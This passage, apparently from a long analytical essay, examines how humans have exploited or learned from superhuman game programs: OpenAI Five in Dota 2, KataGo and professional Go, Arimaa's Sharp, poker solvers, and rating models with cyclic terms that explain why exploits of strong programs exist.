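so a version with a score one point higher than another's appeared about 2.7 times as often. When the current version beat a saved one, the saved version's score fell. When it lost, the score stayed the same, which kept difficult old opponents in use. The team also randomized heroes, items and starting strength to make the games more varied. But it trained no exploiters like the ones in AlphaStar's league.

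To avoid restarting training each time Valve, the game's publisher, changed the rules or OpenAI changed the network, the team used a set of methods it called surgery. For example, it connected a new input to the network with weights of zero. The larger network then played exactly as before, and further training could change the weights if the input proved useful. The team performed more than twenty of these operations in ten months, during which the bots played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota.

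Surgery saved time but probably left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been. OpenAI later trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules. Rerun used about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five and eventually beat it in more than 98% of games.

### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI had begun with a bot for one-against-one play, in which a player wins by killing the opposing hero twice or destroying a tower. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports the bot's results from the week of The International, the world championship held that August. The bot beat Arteezy, a top professional, 10–0, and then Sumail, the leading one-against-one player, 6–0. On stage, it beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0.

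OpenAI was still changing the bot that week. On Monday, the professional Pajkatt won a game by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early. OpenAI then added that item choice to the bot's training. On Thursday, Sumail called the newest version unbeatable, but he beat the previous day's version 2–1. Three games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a top player could compete with a version only a day older.

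OpenAI then let visitors to the championship try to beat the bot by any means they liked. They played more than 1,000 games and found three methods that worked:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared, and kept doing so until dozens were following them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell.
- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made the player fast enough to kill the bot early. The player then had to use that lead to kill it again.
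- **Attacking at once.** Several highly ranked players killed the bot at the start by landing three to five damage spells in quick succession. This took a lot of skill.

OpenAI did not say how many games the visitors won, so we can't tell how reliable these methods were. It thought it could fix the weaknesses they exploited by adding the missing situations to training, as it had done for the magic wand problem. It expected the five-player game to need a more general system that could handle situations absent from its training.

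### Matches against professionals

OpenAI Five's first major public match was on 5 August 2018, against a team that included four former professionals. It won the first two games in 25 minutes or less. For the third, the audience chose the bots' heroes (OpenAI, 2018). According to GosuGamers, the audience deliberately gave them a bad team made up only of cores, heroes that need a lot of gold before they become strong. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost.

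This was closer to a handicap than an exploit, since human opponents can't normally choose the bots' heroes, but it does show how much the choice of heroes matters. When the program chose its own heroes, it estimated its chance of winning with every possible pair of teams and used those estimates to pick.

The table shows this match and the ones that followed, as listed by Berner and colleagues.

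| Date | Opponents | Bots' wins and losses | Length of games in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Won in 22 and 25, lost in 36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret, in private | 1–2 | Won in 17, lost in 49 and 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0–1 | Lost in 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0–1 | Lost in 46 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium, in private | 3–0 | 49, 48 and 32 |
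| January 2019 | SG Esports, in private | 4–0 | 24, 25, 28 and 26 |
| February 2019 | Alliance, in private | 3–0 | 17, 32 and 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 38 and 21 |

Team Secret lost the first game quickly, then won the next two. They may have learned something from the first game, but three games are too few to establish that. But the lengths of the August games fit Berner and colleagues' account of the bots' early style. The bots forced large fights from the start and often won quickly, but if the other team avoided those fights, they fell behind and had no good way to recover. All three of the bots' wins that month took 25 minutes or less, while their five losses took at least 35.

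The bots' two public losses to professionals came at The International. A third party chose the heroes, and The Register (2018) reports that OpenAI had raised the bots' reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds to give people a chance. Until days before the event, each bot also had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items, and the constant supply of healing let the bots keep attacking. At the event, the whole team shared one courier that opponents could kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the bots had good chances for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games and that the new courier rule did not cause the losses. But the bots had trained with the rule for only six days, so it may have mattered more than OpenAI thought. WIN.gg also noticed plain mistakes, such as placing many wards, which reveal parts of the map, in questionable spots.

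The bots then won twelve games in a row against professional teams. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training. The bots' 48- and 49-minute wins over Team Lithium suggest that long games were no longer a serious weakness.

OG, the reigning world champions, chose a first-game lineup to exploit the bots' supposed trouble with early ambushes and unpredictable play, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The lineup included Riki, a hero who can turn invisible. Another OG player killed the bots' creeps before they could join the fighting. The game was close at first, but the bots kept winning team fights and took control. By the program's own estimate, the bots' chance of winning had already risen from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG chose its first hero.

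OG were no longer the strongest team. Irpan (2019) notes that one ranking had them 11th, though he doubted this mattered given the bots' other wins. He also quotes an interview in which OG's captain, N0tail, said his team would win at least one of five more games and would win very reliably if it could play 50. N0tail thought the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision (what each team can see).

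### Four days of open play

OpenAI tested this idea on the public five days later. The Arena was open for 78 hours, from the evening of 18 April to midnight on 21 April. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI switched off the bots' learning during the event, so every team faced an unchanging opponent. The training run itself continued until 22 April.

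Both sides had to choose from 17 heroes, and OpenAI also excluded items that let a player control several units at once. These limits greatly narrowed what people could try. Seventeen heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of teams, compared with about 22 quadrillion for the full pool of 117. OpenAI had tried training with 25 heroes, but the bots did not reach professional level with the added heroes in time.

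Berner and colleagues count 3,193 teams and 7,257 competitive games, of which the bots won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42. The wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes right after the heroes had been chosen. Without those, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. Players mostly quit when they were losing, so leaving out all the abandoned games probably makes the bots look slightly weaker than they were.

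Humans first beat the bots after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Only 29 teams won, fewer than one in a hundred, and most of their players were experts. GamesBeat reports that the winning players had an average rating of 6,500, while a rating of 5,000 put a player in about the top 5%.

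The wins were heavily concentrated, and on any count very few teams won more than once. One team won ten games, which leaves 32 wins for the other 28 teams. Each of those teams won at least once, so at most four can have won more than once. Press reports of shorter streaks don't quite fit these totals. GamesBeat reports that four teams won two in a row and three won three, while Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three teams besides the leading one won three in a row. Three more teams with three wins each would leave only 23 wins for the remaining 25 teams.

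### How one team won ten games

ONE Esports gives the fullest account of how the leading team played, and describes its ten wins as a streak. The team avoided fights and split-pushed, attacking buildings in separate lanes instead of moving as a group. The players also cut the bots' creep waves by killing the creeps early. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no attacking creeps are nearby, so this kept the bots from breaking into the team's base.

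The players also used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the Ancient was exposed, the bots were slow to defend it. MaNa's transport raids had beaten AlphaStar in a similar way.

Self-play is a plausible explanation. Large team fights were central to how the bots played, so they may have had little practice against a team that avoided such fights. Training also couldn't improve how the bots bought items or controlled the courier, because those decisions followed simple rules written by OpenAI's programmers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, called these scripted parts a clear weakness, but said the bots could still learn to handle invisibility.

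OG had tried invisibility and creep cutting five days earlier and still lost. They may have lacked the rest of the method, or the time to practise it. Nobody has published a game-by-game study of the Arena losses, so it's hard to say which part of the method mattered most.

### Robust lead or unfinished search

Brockman argued that the Arena was reassuring. Players shared the bots' weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, but no one found an exploit that was easy to carry out. Teams that won at least once won only 24% of their games. The one-against-one bot had done worse. Visitors to a single event found three ways to beat it.

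The 99.4% win rate is weaker support for this view than it looks. Most challengers were amateurs, and a top human team would also beat nearly all of them. They also had little chance to learn, since the average team played only 2.3 games. The teams that won at least once played about six games each. Practice may have helped them, but playing more games also gave them more chances to win one by luck.

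The ten wins are hard to explain by luck. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and one that won three games in four would do it about 6% of the time. The players very probably used an exploit that they had learned by playing a frozen program, rather than winning on skill alone. Their method targeted errors that a good human team would be unlikely to keep making, such as leaving the Ancient undefended.

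It is less certain whether other teams could have copied the method. WIN.gg reported that three teams had beaten the bots after the first 1,000 games. If the 29 winning teams had appeared at a steady rate, about four would have won by then, so there is little sign that the method was spreading quickly. It also required five coordinated players to avoid fights for a whole game, which is much harder than one person learning a trick. But the Arena was open for only 78 hours, and N0tail's 50 games would have taken nearly half of that time, about 37 hours at the usual game length.

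A few strong teams could probably have learned to win regularly within weeks, while most amateurs would have kept losing. OpenAI might have stopped those teams by training the bots against split-pushing and replacing the scripted parts. Instead, it retired OpenAI Five from competition, so neither side had a chance to respond. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, but that doesn't show how it would have done against people using this method.

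### Later programs in team games

Bots from the Chinese company Tencent later faced far more open play than OpenAI's. For five days in May 2020, Tencent let high-ranked players of Honor of Kings, a five-against-five phone game similar to Dota 2, challenge its bots. By Tencent's count, the bots won 97.7% of 642,047 games. People won more than 14,000 times, but this total doesn't show whether the same players won repeatedly or whether they improved with practice.

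On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends, another five-against-five game, during 2026. Sheep Esports reports that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted, although the date and details were still open. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok would have to watch the screen through a camera, and its reactions and clicking would be limited to human speed. OpenAI's bots had received everything visible to their team at once, directly from the game. No match between Grok and a professional team appears to have taken place by early December 2026.

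## What players learned from the machines

The team that won ten games against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots had learned to beat that particular program. Most people who study game programs, however, want to play better against other people. Whether their improvement also narrows the machine's lead depends on how fast the machine improves.

Human ratings can't show whether professionals as a group have improved. If every professional improves by the same amount, their results against each other stay the same, and so do their ratings. Researchers have therefore used strong programs to judge human play, most thoroughly in Go.

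### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after the human move and after its own. The human move's score is 100 minus the difference between those estimates in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the professional's, the professional's move scores 97.

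Scores hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. The average gain was 0.60 points a move. Shin and colleagues compared each player's scores over time, so the rise doesn't come simply from stronger players replacing weaker ones.

A professional makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gain adds up to about 18 percentage points. By KataGo's estimate, a professional who had improved this much would leave the opening with about a 68% chance of winning against one who had not. This rough figure assumes both sides play the rest of the game like KataGo. Between humans, a small lead after the opening matters less because later mistakes often reverse it.

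Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that departed from all earlier recorded games. After 2016, these new moves began to appear earlier in the game, and their average deficit relative to other moves shrank from 0.61 points to 0.09. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged professionals to explore, and that exploring may have improved their decisions.

The evidence for this idea is limited. Each game has just one new move among its first 60, so even with a gain of 1.11 points, new moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. They may have led to positions that professionals then played better, but the study doesn't establish that.

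The essayist Henrik Karlsson went much further, writing that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. A reader replied that he had misread a graph. The results from Shin and colleagues don't support his claim either, because they show that individual players improved on average, not that the weakest surpassed the former best.

### Copied openings or better judgment

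Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had raised their scores by memorizing what the programs played. They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although about 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody had played before by move 21. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line improved as well.

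These tests rule out memorized games better than memorized parts of games. Go players learn standard sequences for each corner, and a position can be new as a whole even if all four corners are familiar. Professionals' play also changed most visibly in the corners. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) traced these sequences through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, counting the first eight alternating moves in a corner as one pattern. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total before players could use a strong program at home, and as much as 37% afterwards. One pattern that professionals had almost never played rose to 18.7%.

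The strongest players converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think top players are better at working out how to continue after a move that the program recommends without an explanation. Professionals also spent less time on the standard patterns and saved it for later in the game, when preparation helps less.

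*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (2025) scored 749,190 moves and found the largest gains early in the game, which would fit if memorized openings explain much of the improvement. But *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) links the improvement to seeing an AI's reasoning as well as its moves, including the continuations it considers and how it evaluates them. If copying moves were enough, AlphaGo's published games should have produced much of the improvement. Professionals probably gained from both memorizing openings and studying the AI's reasoning, though nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

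Whatever judgment players acquired from AI is hard to put into words. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says top players have not yet worked out the general principles behind AI moves (quoted in Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*). Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, describes learning from AI as developing a gut feeling.

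Griffin also reports a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League in which Shin Jin-seo's moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. That is a difference of about ten moves in a 220-move game. Mok Jin-seok, head coach of the Korean national team, likewise says in Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo* that Shin absorbs AI's moves better than other professionals. But how often a player matches AI is a crude measure of strength, because a position often has several moves of nearly equal value.

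### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero and teach them to chess players. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished positions where it followed one plan from those where it preferred another. They kept only patterns that were poorly represented in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

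Four top grandmasters took part. They first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations. All four improved when they then tried new positions built around the same concepts.

This is good evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero that they would not easily find in human games, but much weaker evidence about the gap between humans and machines. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with similar puzzles. The researchers also chose positions where the concept mattered, whereas a grandmaster in a real game would have to notice that without help. Nobody has tested whether the lessons improve a grandmaster's results, let alone results against a top engine.

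### Poker solvers

Poker professionals study with solvers, programs that calculate a near-equilibrium strategy for one situation at a time. The player enters the shared cards, the pot size, the hands each side might hold and the bet sizes to consider. The solver returns how often to bet, call or fold with each hand. No one can memorize the answers for every situation, so players look for rules that cover many of them, such as which weak hands make the best bluffs. Some players glance at the second hand of a watch when they need to act at random.

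Solvers have changed how professional poker players prepare, but there seems to be no poker study comparable to the work on Go. Such a study would be harder to do because poker records often omit the cards of players who folded, whereas a Go position is fully visible. Even when the cards are known, one bluff is little evidence of whether a player bluffs too often.

Studying equilibrium strategy could have stopped the specialists' losses to Libratus, but they would have had to adapt to Libratus in particular to fully exploit its remaining mistakes.

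### Arimaa, a game designed to resist computers

Arimaa players could learn in both ways for more than a decade. Omar Syed, a computer engineer, invented the game in 2002 after Kasparov's loss to Deep Blue. He wanted a game that people could play with a chess set but that would be harder for computers than chess.

Each side has 16 pieces of six different strengths, from one elephant down to eight rabbits. A player usually wins by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. Each turn, a player can take up to four steps of one square each and divide them among several pieces. A strong piece can push or pull a weaker one beside it. Four squares are traps, where a piece is lost unless a friendly piece stands next to it.

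Wu reports in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* that an Arimaa player has about 17,000 legal moves per turn on average, compared with about 30 in chess. Looking ahead one turn for each side therefore means about 289 million sequences. People can plan without examining most of these moves because the pieces move slowly. Captures are also harder to force than in chess, and elephants defending traps often cause a deadlock. The players then need long-term judgment more than calculation, as in closed chess positions.

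Syed (2015) recalls offering $10,000 for a program that could defeat the top human Arimaa player before 2020. In the first match in 2004, he beat a program called Bomb 8–0, according to the official Arimaa site. Three people defended the prize in later years. The programs ran on ordinary desktop hardware.

Arimaa's practice rules helped human players. Under the 2005 rules, programs from that year's computer championship went into a public online game room after the match, and their developers could not limit how long or how often people played them. Humans had most of a year to practice against the latest programs before the next match. The top two programs also played screening games against people to decide which would advance to the match, which gave humans an early look at the new versions.

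For several years, old versions of Bomb were excellent practice for defenders because the program they were preparing to face had hardly changed. Its developer, David Fotland, stopped working on it after 2005, but it kept winning the computer championship through 2008.

The general method resembled anti-computer chess, but Arimaa programs also had a weakness specific to the game, involving the elephant blockade. A piece can push a weaker one only into an empty square, so a player can block in the enemy elephant with pieces that have others directly behind them. The elephant then can't defend its side's trap squares elsewhere, but the harm may not appear until many moves beyond the point where the program's search stops.

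Humans won convincingly at Arimaa every year through 2014. In 2015 they lost to Sharp, a program written by David Wu, who later created KataGo. Wu had earlier used records of expert games to teach Sharp which moves to examine first. For 2015 he found better ways to identify promising moves, so Sharp could search the others less deeply. Chess engines had long done this, but Wu knew of no earlier success with it in Arimaa. He also improved the evaluation function and added rules for particular weaknesses, including elephant blockades.

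Sharp won 28 of its 30 screening games, then beat the three defenders 7–2. A program only as strong as the defenders would win at least seven of nine games about 9% of the time. Wu thought some luck was probably involved and described Sharp as at least close to the level of top players, so the result doesn't establish that it was superhuman.

Practice against a program can quickly go out of date. By Wu's measurements, Sharp had gained 400 rating points since the previous year's competition, which would make it a ten-to-one favorite over the version people had been able to study. Sharp's win ended the contest, so the human defenders never got an official rematch after a year of practice against it.

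### How fast each side improved

These Elo figures allow only a rough comparison of the rates of improvement, because nobody measured humans and programs on the same scale over the same years.

| Game | Human improvement | Program improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Go | At most about 130 from better opening moves, 2016–2021 | At least 600, from AlphaGo in 2016 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017 |
| Chess | 31 in the highest rating ever reached, 1999–2014 | Roughly 800, 2002–2026 |
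| Arimaa | Not measured | About 600 over two years, to early 2015 |

The human figure for Go comes from using the 68% chance of winning after the opening as an expected score. The program figure comes from AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win, which Griffin mentions, over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A program that wins 100 games in a row probably has a true win rate of at least 97%, which implies a lead of about 600 rating points. In chess, the highest human rating rose from Kasparov's 2,851 in 1999 to Carlsen's 2,882, while engines went from drawing with Kramnik to ratings of about 3,600.

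Each figure has problems. Chess ratings mainly compare players with their contemporaries, so they can miss improvement that everyone shares. Wu measured Sharp's gains in fast games against its own older versions, which may exaggerate how much it improved against humans. The Go study left out moves after the 60th. Even if we double the human figure for Go and halve the program's, the program gained more in about a year and a half than professionals did in five years.

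Go programs can't keep improving as fast as they have if they are already near perfect play, so human study may now close some of the gap. But a professional who has learned KataGo's openings perfectly only reaches the middle game in an even position, and still has to outplay KataGo from there.

The clearest test of human progress would be a match against an old, unchanged program. Griffin reports that the Korea Baduk Association has asked Google DeepMind for a match between Shin Jin-seo and AlphaGo, though none appears to have taken place. Shin thinks he could win by targeting flaws that AlphaGo still had in 2016. A win would show that a professional can now beat the program that beat Lee, but not necessarily that Shin plays as well as it does in ordinary play.

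## Which features of a game predict whether the machine's lead lasts

Programs have mostly improved faster than the people who study them, so a superhuman program is more likely to lose to an exploit than to better ordinary play. Eight features could explain why some programs have been much easier to exploit than others: whether the program searches during play, how much of the space of positions its training covers, whether the game has hidden information and an equilibrium guarantee applies, whether strategies can beat each other in a cycle, how much the program relies on speed, whether there is a ceiling on how well anyone can play, whether the program stays frozen, and how many tries and how much access people get.

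| Program | Search | Hidden information | Training or protection against exploits | What people could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Deep Fritz, 2002 | Yes | No | Fixes made by hand | Practise against a frozen copy for months | Drew 4–4 with Kramnik |
| Chess: top engines since 2006 | Yes | No | Fixes by hand, later neural evaluation | Download them and practise for years | No known exploit that works at tournament speed |
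| Go: KataGo, 2022–2024 | Yes | No | Self-play, later some prepared positions | Download it and practise for years | Superhuman in ordinary play, but lost to ring attacks |
| Limit hold'em: Cepheus | No | Yes | Almost exact equilibrium | Play it online | A perfect opponent wins almost nothing |
| No-limit hold'em: Libratus | Yes | Yes | Approximate equilibrium, repaired nightly | Play 120,000 hands in 20 days | Beat all four specialists |
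| Stratego: Ataraxos | Yes | Yes | Self-play towards equilibrium | Play 20 games against a fixed strategy | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |
| StarCraft II: final AlphaStar | No | Yes | League with exploiters | Meet it anonymously on the ladder | Just below top professionals; no prepared opponent |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five | No | Yes | Self-play, including old versions | Challenge a frozen program for 78 hours | Won 99.4%, but one team beat it ten times |
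| Arimaa: Sharp | Yes | No | Hand-written rules for known weaknesses | Play 30 screening games, then nine in the match | Won 7–2; no rematch |

### Search and training

Search is a weaker predictor of a lasting lead than one might expect. Deep Fritz and KataGo both use search, but Deep Fritz could only draw with Kramnik, and KataGo is vulnerable to ring attacks. Cepheus, which plays from a stored strategy instead of searching, is the hardest program in the table to exploit.

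Within one program, though, more search usually helps. Wang and colleagues examined six positions in which KataGo's last chance to save its ring came three moves before the capture. KataGo chose the wrong move in all six at 1,600 visits a move, but found the right one in five at 500,000. The sixth took between 1 million and 2.5 million. The attacker adjusted too. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, every trap was at least five moves long. Search therefore protects a program best against opponents who haven't had the chance to learn how far ahead it searches.

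Gaps in training explain the failures better than the size of the game does. In Go, rings of stones at risk of capture rarely arise in self-play, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had probably trained against few opponents who kept raiding their buildings instead of fighting. No-limit hold'em and Go are both too large for training to cover fully, but Libratus could calculate a reply to an unfamiliar bet overnight, whereas KataGo had to learn about rings from examples.

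However, coverage is of limited use as a predictor, because people usually notice what the training left out only after somebody has exploited it. Before 2022, KataGo's users had no particular reason to think that its training had left out rings but not other rare shapes.

### Hidden information and draws

The useful predictor is a program's measured distance from equilibrium, whatever game it plays. Hidden information doesn't decide the outcome, since poker, StarCraft and Dota all have it and their programs fared very differently. The poker program Cepheus is safe because its strategy is so close to equilibrium that, by its developers' calculation, even a best response would win very little. Chess and Go have perfect strategies too, and a program that played one would be just as safe, but nobody can compute them. Wang and colleagues suggest that methods developed for poker and Stratego might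 make Go programs more robust than plain self-play does.

Hidden information slows human learning because luck obscures whether a new idea works. Libratus's margin had a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) a hand over 120,000 hands. Over 1,000 hands, the standard error would be about 11 times as large, or 440 mbb. A professional could try a trick for 1,000 hands, gain 300 mbb a hand, and still be unsure that it worked. By contrast, a Go player who captures a ring can see at once what went wrong for the program.

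A machine's lead can only grow so large in a game where perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. In 1992 the checkers champion Marion Tinsley drew 33 of his 39 games against the program Chinook. Chinook's developers proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so no program can keep beating a person who makes hardly any mistakes.

Draws may also help protect a chess engine's lead, because a human who reaches a fortress, a defensive position the engine can't break through, usually gets only half a point. The difficulty of forcing a fortress from the opening probably matters more, since a human who could do it every game would score 50% and erase the lead.

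### Speed, updates and access

When a machine leads because it is faster, people can't easily reduce the lead through practice, since they can shorten their reaction times only a little. But the lead depends on the rules, which organizers can change to limit the machine's speed, as DeepMind did when it tightened AlphaStar's action limits.

The number of tries opponents get, their access to a copy of the program, and whether the program changes are closely connected. People or their attack programs found the clearest exploits in programs that did not change: KataGo, which anyone could download; OpenAI Five, during its open weekend; and the Rybka engine that masters could play repeatedly online. Libratus's opponents also found weaknesses, but nightly repairs removed them.

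Even an update made for another purpose can make an attack less effective. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary able to beat the latest KataGo did poorly against a much earlier version, and that an attack on the early version worked poorly against later ones. An opponent may therefore need a new attack after each update, though retraining an existing attack often takes less compute than finding the first one.

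Access to a machine doesn't guarantee that people will find an exploit. Chess players have had strong engines at home for two decades without finding an exploit that works at tournament speed. But where people had little access, as with Ataraxos and AlphaStar, the absence of an exploit is only weak evidence that the machine's lead will last.

### Ratings with a cyclic term

Non-transitivity is the feature that ratings leave out, and researchers have found ways to add it. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, extend Elo by giving each player extra numbers that describe style as well as strength. In the simplest version, player A has a rating r_A and two style numbers, x_A and y_A. With everything measured in rating points, A's probability of beating B is

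P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(r_A − r_B + x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B)/400))

The two products form the cyclic term. Swapping A and B reverses its sign, so whatever one player gains from the match-up, the other loses. If all the style numbers are zero, the formula reduces to ordinary Elo.

Three players with equal ratings form a rock-paper-scissors cycle if their style numbers place them at evenly spaced points on a circle. Each player then has the same advantage over the next one around. If the circle is large enough to make the cyclic term 200 points, each player beats the next 76% of the time, though Elo would predict 50% for every pair.

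Balduzzi and colleagues tested the idea on results from eight Go programs, three of which beat one another in a cycle. A version of AlphaGo that used its position-evaluating network beat one that used its move-choosing network 70% of the time. The move-choosing version won every game against Zen, an older program, and Zen beat the position-evaluating version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favorite in two of these three match-ups. The extended formula predicted all three favorites correctly, with win probabilities of 72%, 98% and 55%.

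The correction for KataGo is much larger. The ring adversary's 97% win rate against it corresponds to a lead of 400·log10(0.97/0.03), or about 600 rating points. But the adversary ranked about 17 kyu against people, below GnuGo, an old program that plays at 10 or 11 kyu. Wang and colleagues estimate from published results between programs that Lee Sedol was 2,068 points above GnuGo. KataGo at 512 visits is another 655 points above the top human of 2022, who was presumably at least as strong as Lee. KataGo is therefore about 2,700 points above the adversary.

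Based on ratings alone, the adversary would win about one in six million games. To win 97% of them, it has to overcome the 2,700-point rating gap and gain another 600 points, so the cyclic term must be worth about 3,300 points. For comparison, AlphaGo's position-evaluating version outperformed its move-choosing version by only about 210 points more than Elo predicted.

The 3,300-point rating gap is a rough estimate from a chain of indirect comparisons, and the adversary's rank may be too low because it searched as if its human opponents were KataGo. Even if the true gap were half as large, the cyclic term would still be nearly 2,000 points. KataGo's developers could not have seen this in an ordinary rating list, because the cyclic term is specific to a pair of players and nobody had yet created the adversary.

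A mismatch with Elo doesn't always mean there is a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues first calculate each player's average strength, then treat whatever it doesn't explain as cyclic. Bertrand and colleagues criticize fixing the strengths first, because real games can be transitive even when rating gaps don't add up. In their three-player example, the first player beats the second 55% of the time, a lead of about 35 Elo points, and the second beats the third 95% of the time, a lead of about 510. If the gaps added up, the first would lead the third by about 545 points. It leads by only 35, but it is still favored against both other players, so there is no cycle. KataGo's case is a true cycle because the adversary beats KataGo but loses to novices, whom KataGo beats.

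### The spinning top

How non-transitive a game is might predict whether a machine stays ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that games people enjoy have a common structure. Practice has to make players better overall, or they would have no reason to practice, but there also have to be different styles that counter one another. They expect the number of styles to grow from the worst play to the middle and shrink again near the best, giving the structure the shape of a spinning top.

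"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that almost any long game contains enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Suppose two Go programs begin by placing stones only on their own halves of the board. With about 180 points each, the order of their moves can carry some 1,000 bits of information, enough for each program to identify itself. Each then consults an agreed table of who should beat whom, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern, including a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. By a similar argument, players can exchange at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota.

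These strategies deliberately lose games, so the proof doesn't show whether strong players form cycles. But it does mean that the existence of cycles can't distinguish games where the machine's lead is safe from games where it isn't.

To study stronger play, Czarnecki and colleagues measured nine games. Eight were small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each of these eight, they created about 1,000 players by varying how far ahead a program searched, adding random choices and including some players that tried to lose. For the ninth, StarCraft II, they used about 900 agents from AlphaStar's league.

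They then sorted the players by Nash clustering, which finds an equilibrium mixture of all the players, puts everyone in that mixture into the top cluster, removes them and repeats the process with the rest. A large cluster contains many players who are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In all nine games, the clusters were largest in the middle and smaller towards both ends.

In other games, the clusters of strategies grow as players get stronger. In Blotto, players secretly divide units among several fields and try to win the most fields, and better players must mix more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, behaves similarly. But Cepheus is nearly unexploitable at a much larger form of poker, so a machine can still lead in a game with many styles near the top if it can compute the right mixture.

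Human games provide a partial check. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used more than a billion online games and found the most cycles at ratings between 1,300 and 1,700 and fewer above that range. However, they treated each rating band as one strategy, which averages out differences between individual players. Where two bands had no games against each other, they used Elo's prediction, which contains no cycles. *JiangJun* (2023) also reports non-transitivity in human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

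Under the spinning-top model, a program as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to weak opponents. Wang and colleagues cite their attack as evidence against that expectation, and they are right about individual programs. In a population of just KataGo, the adversary and a novice who always beats the adversary, Nash clustering would put all three in the top cluster, with equilibrium weights of about 34% each for KataGo and the adversary and 32% for the novice.

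This exposes a gap in the measurements without refuting them. The board-game players came from adjusting general search programs, and none had trained to beat one particular opponent. AlphaStar's league did include exploiters, but Czarnecki and colleagues warn that the league's shape reflects how AlphaStar trained and not necessarily StarCraft itself. A narrow top in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that a strong program is hard to exploit.

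### Estimating exploitability across games

A more direct test is to train an attacker against the program and see how much it wins. Timbers and colleagues froze the program and let the attacker use tree search, with the program's own move probabilities predicting its turns. If the program holds hidden cards, the attacker samples possible hands according to how likely they are given the program's actions so far. A neural network trained on the games evaluates positions that the search can't play out to the end.

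They first checked this method on two small games where they could also compute the exact answer, Leduc poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Their neural-network attackers won 86% of the maximum possible from a random Leduc player and 94% from a random Liar's Dice player. In both games, a program trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was slightly more exploitable than the random player.

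In Leduc, a near-equilibrium player won only about 30% of what a best response could have won from the trained program, compared with 87% in Liar's Dice. A program that loses by a modest margin to an almost perfect player may therefore still be easy to exploit.

Different attackers can also miss different weaknesses. In no-limit poker with four allowed actions, the trained attacker won 99% of the maximum from a random player, while the one-step local best response test won 65%. Against a player who always called, the one-step test won 99% because it assumes that the opponent will call, while the trained attacker won only 69%.

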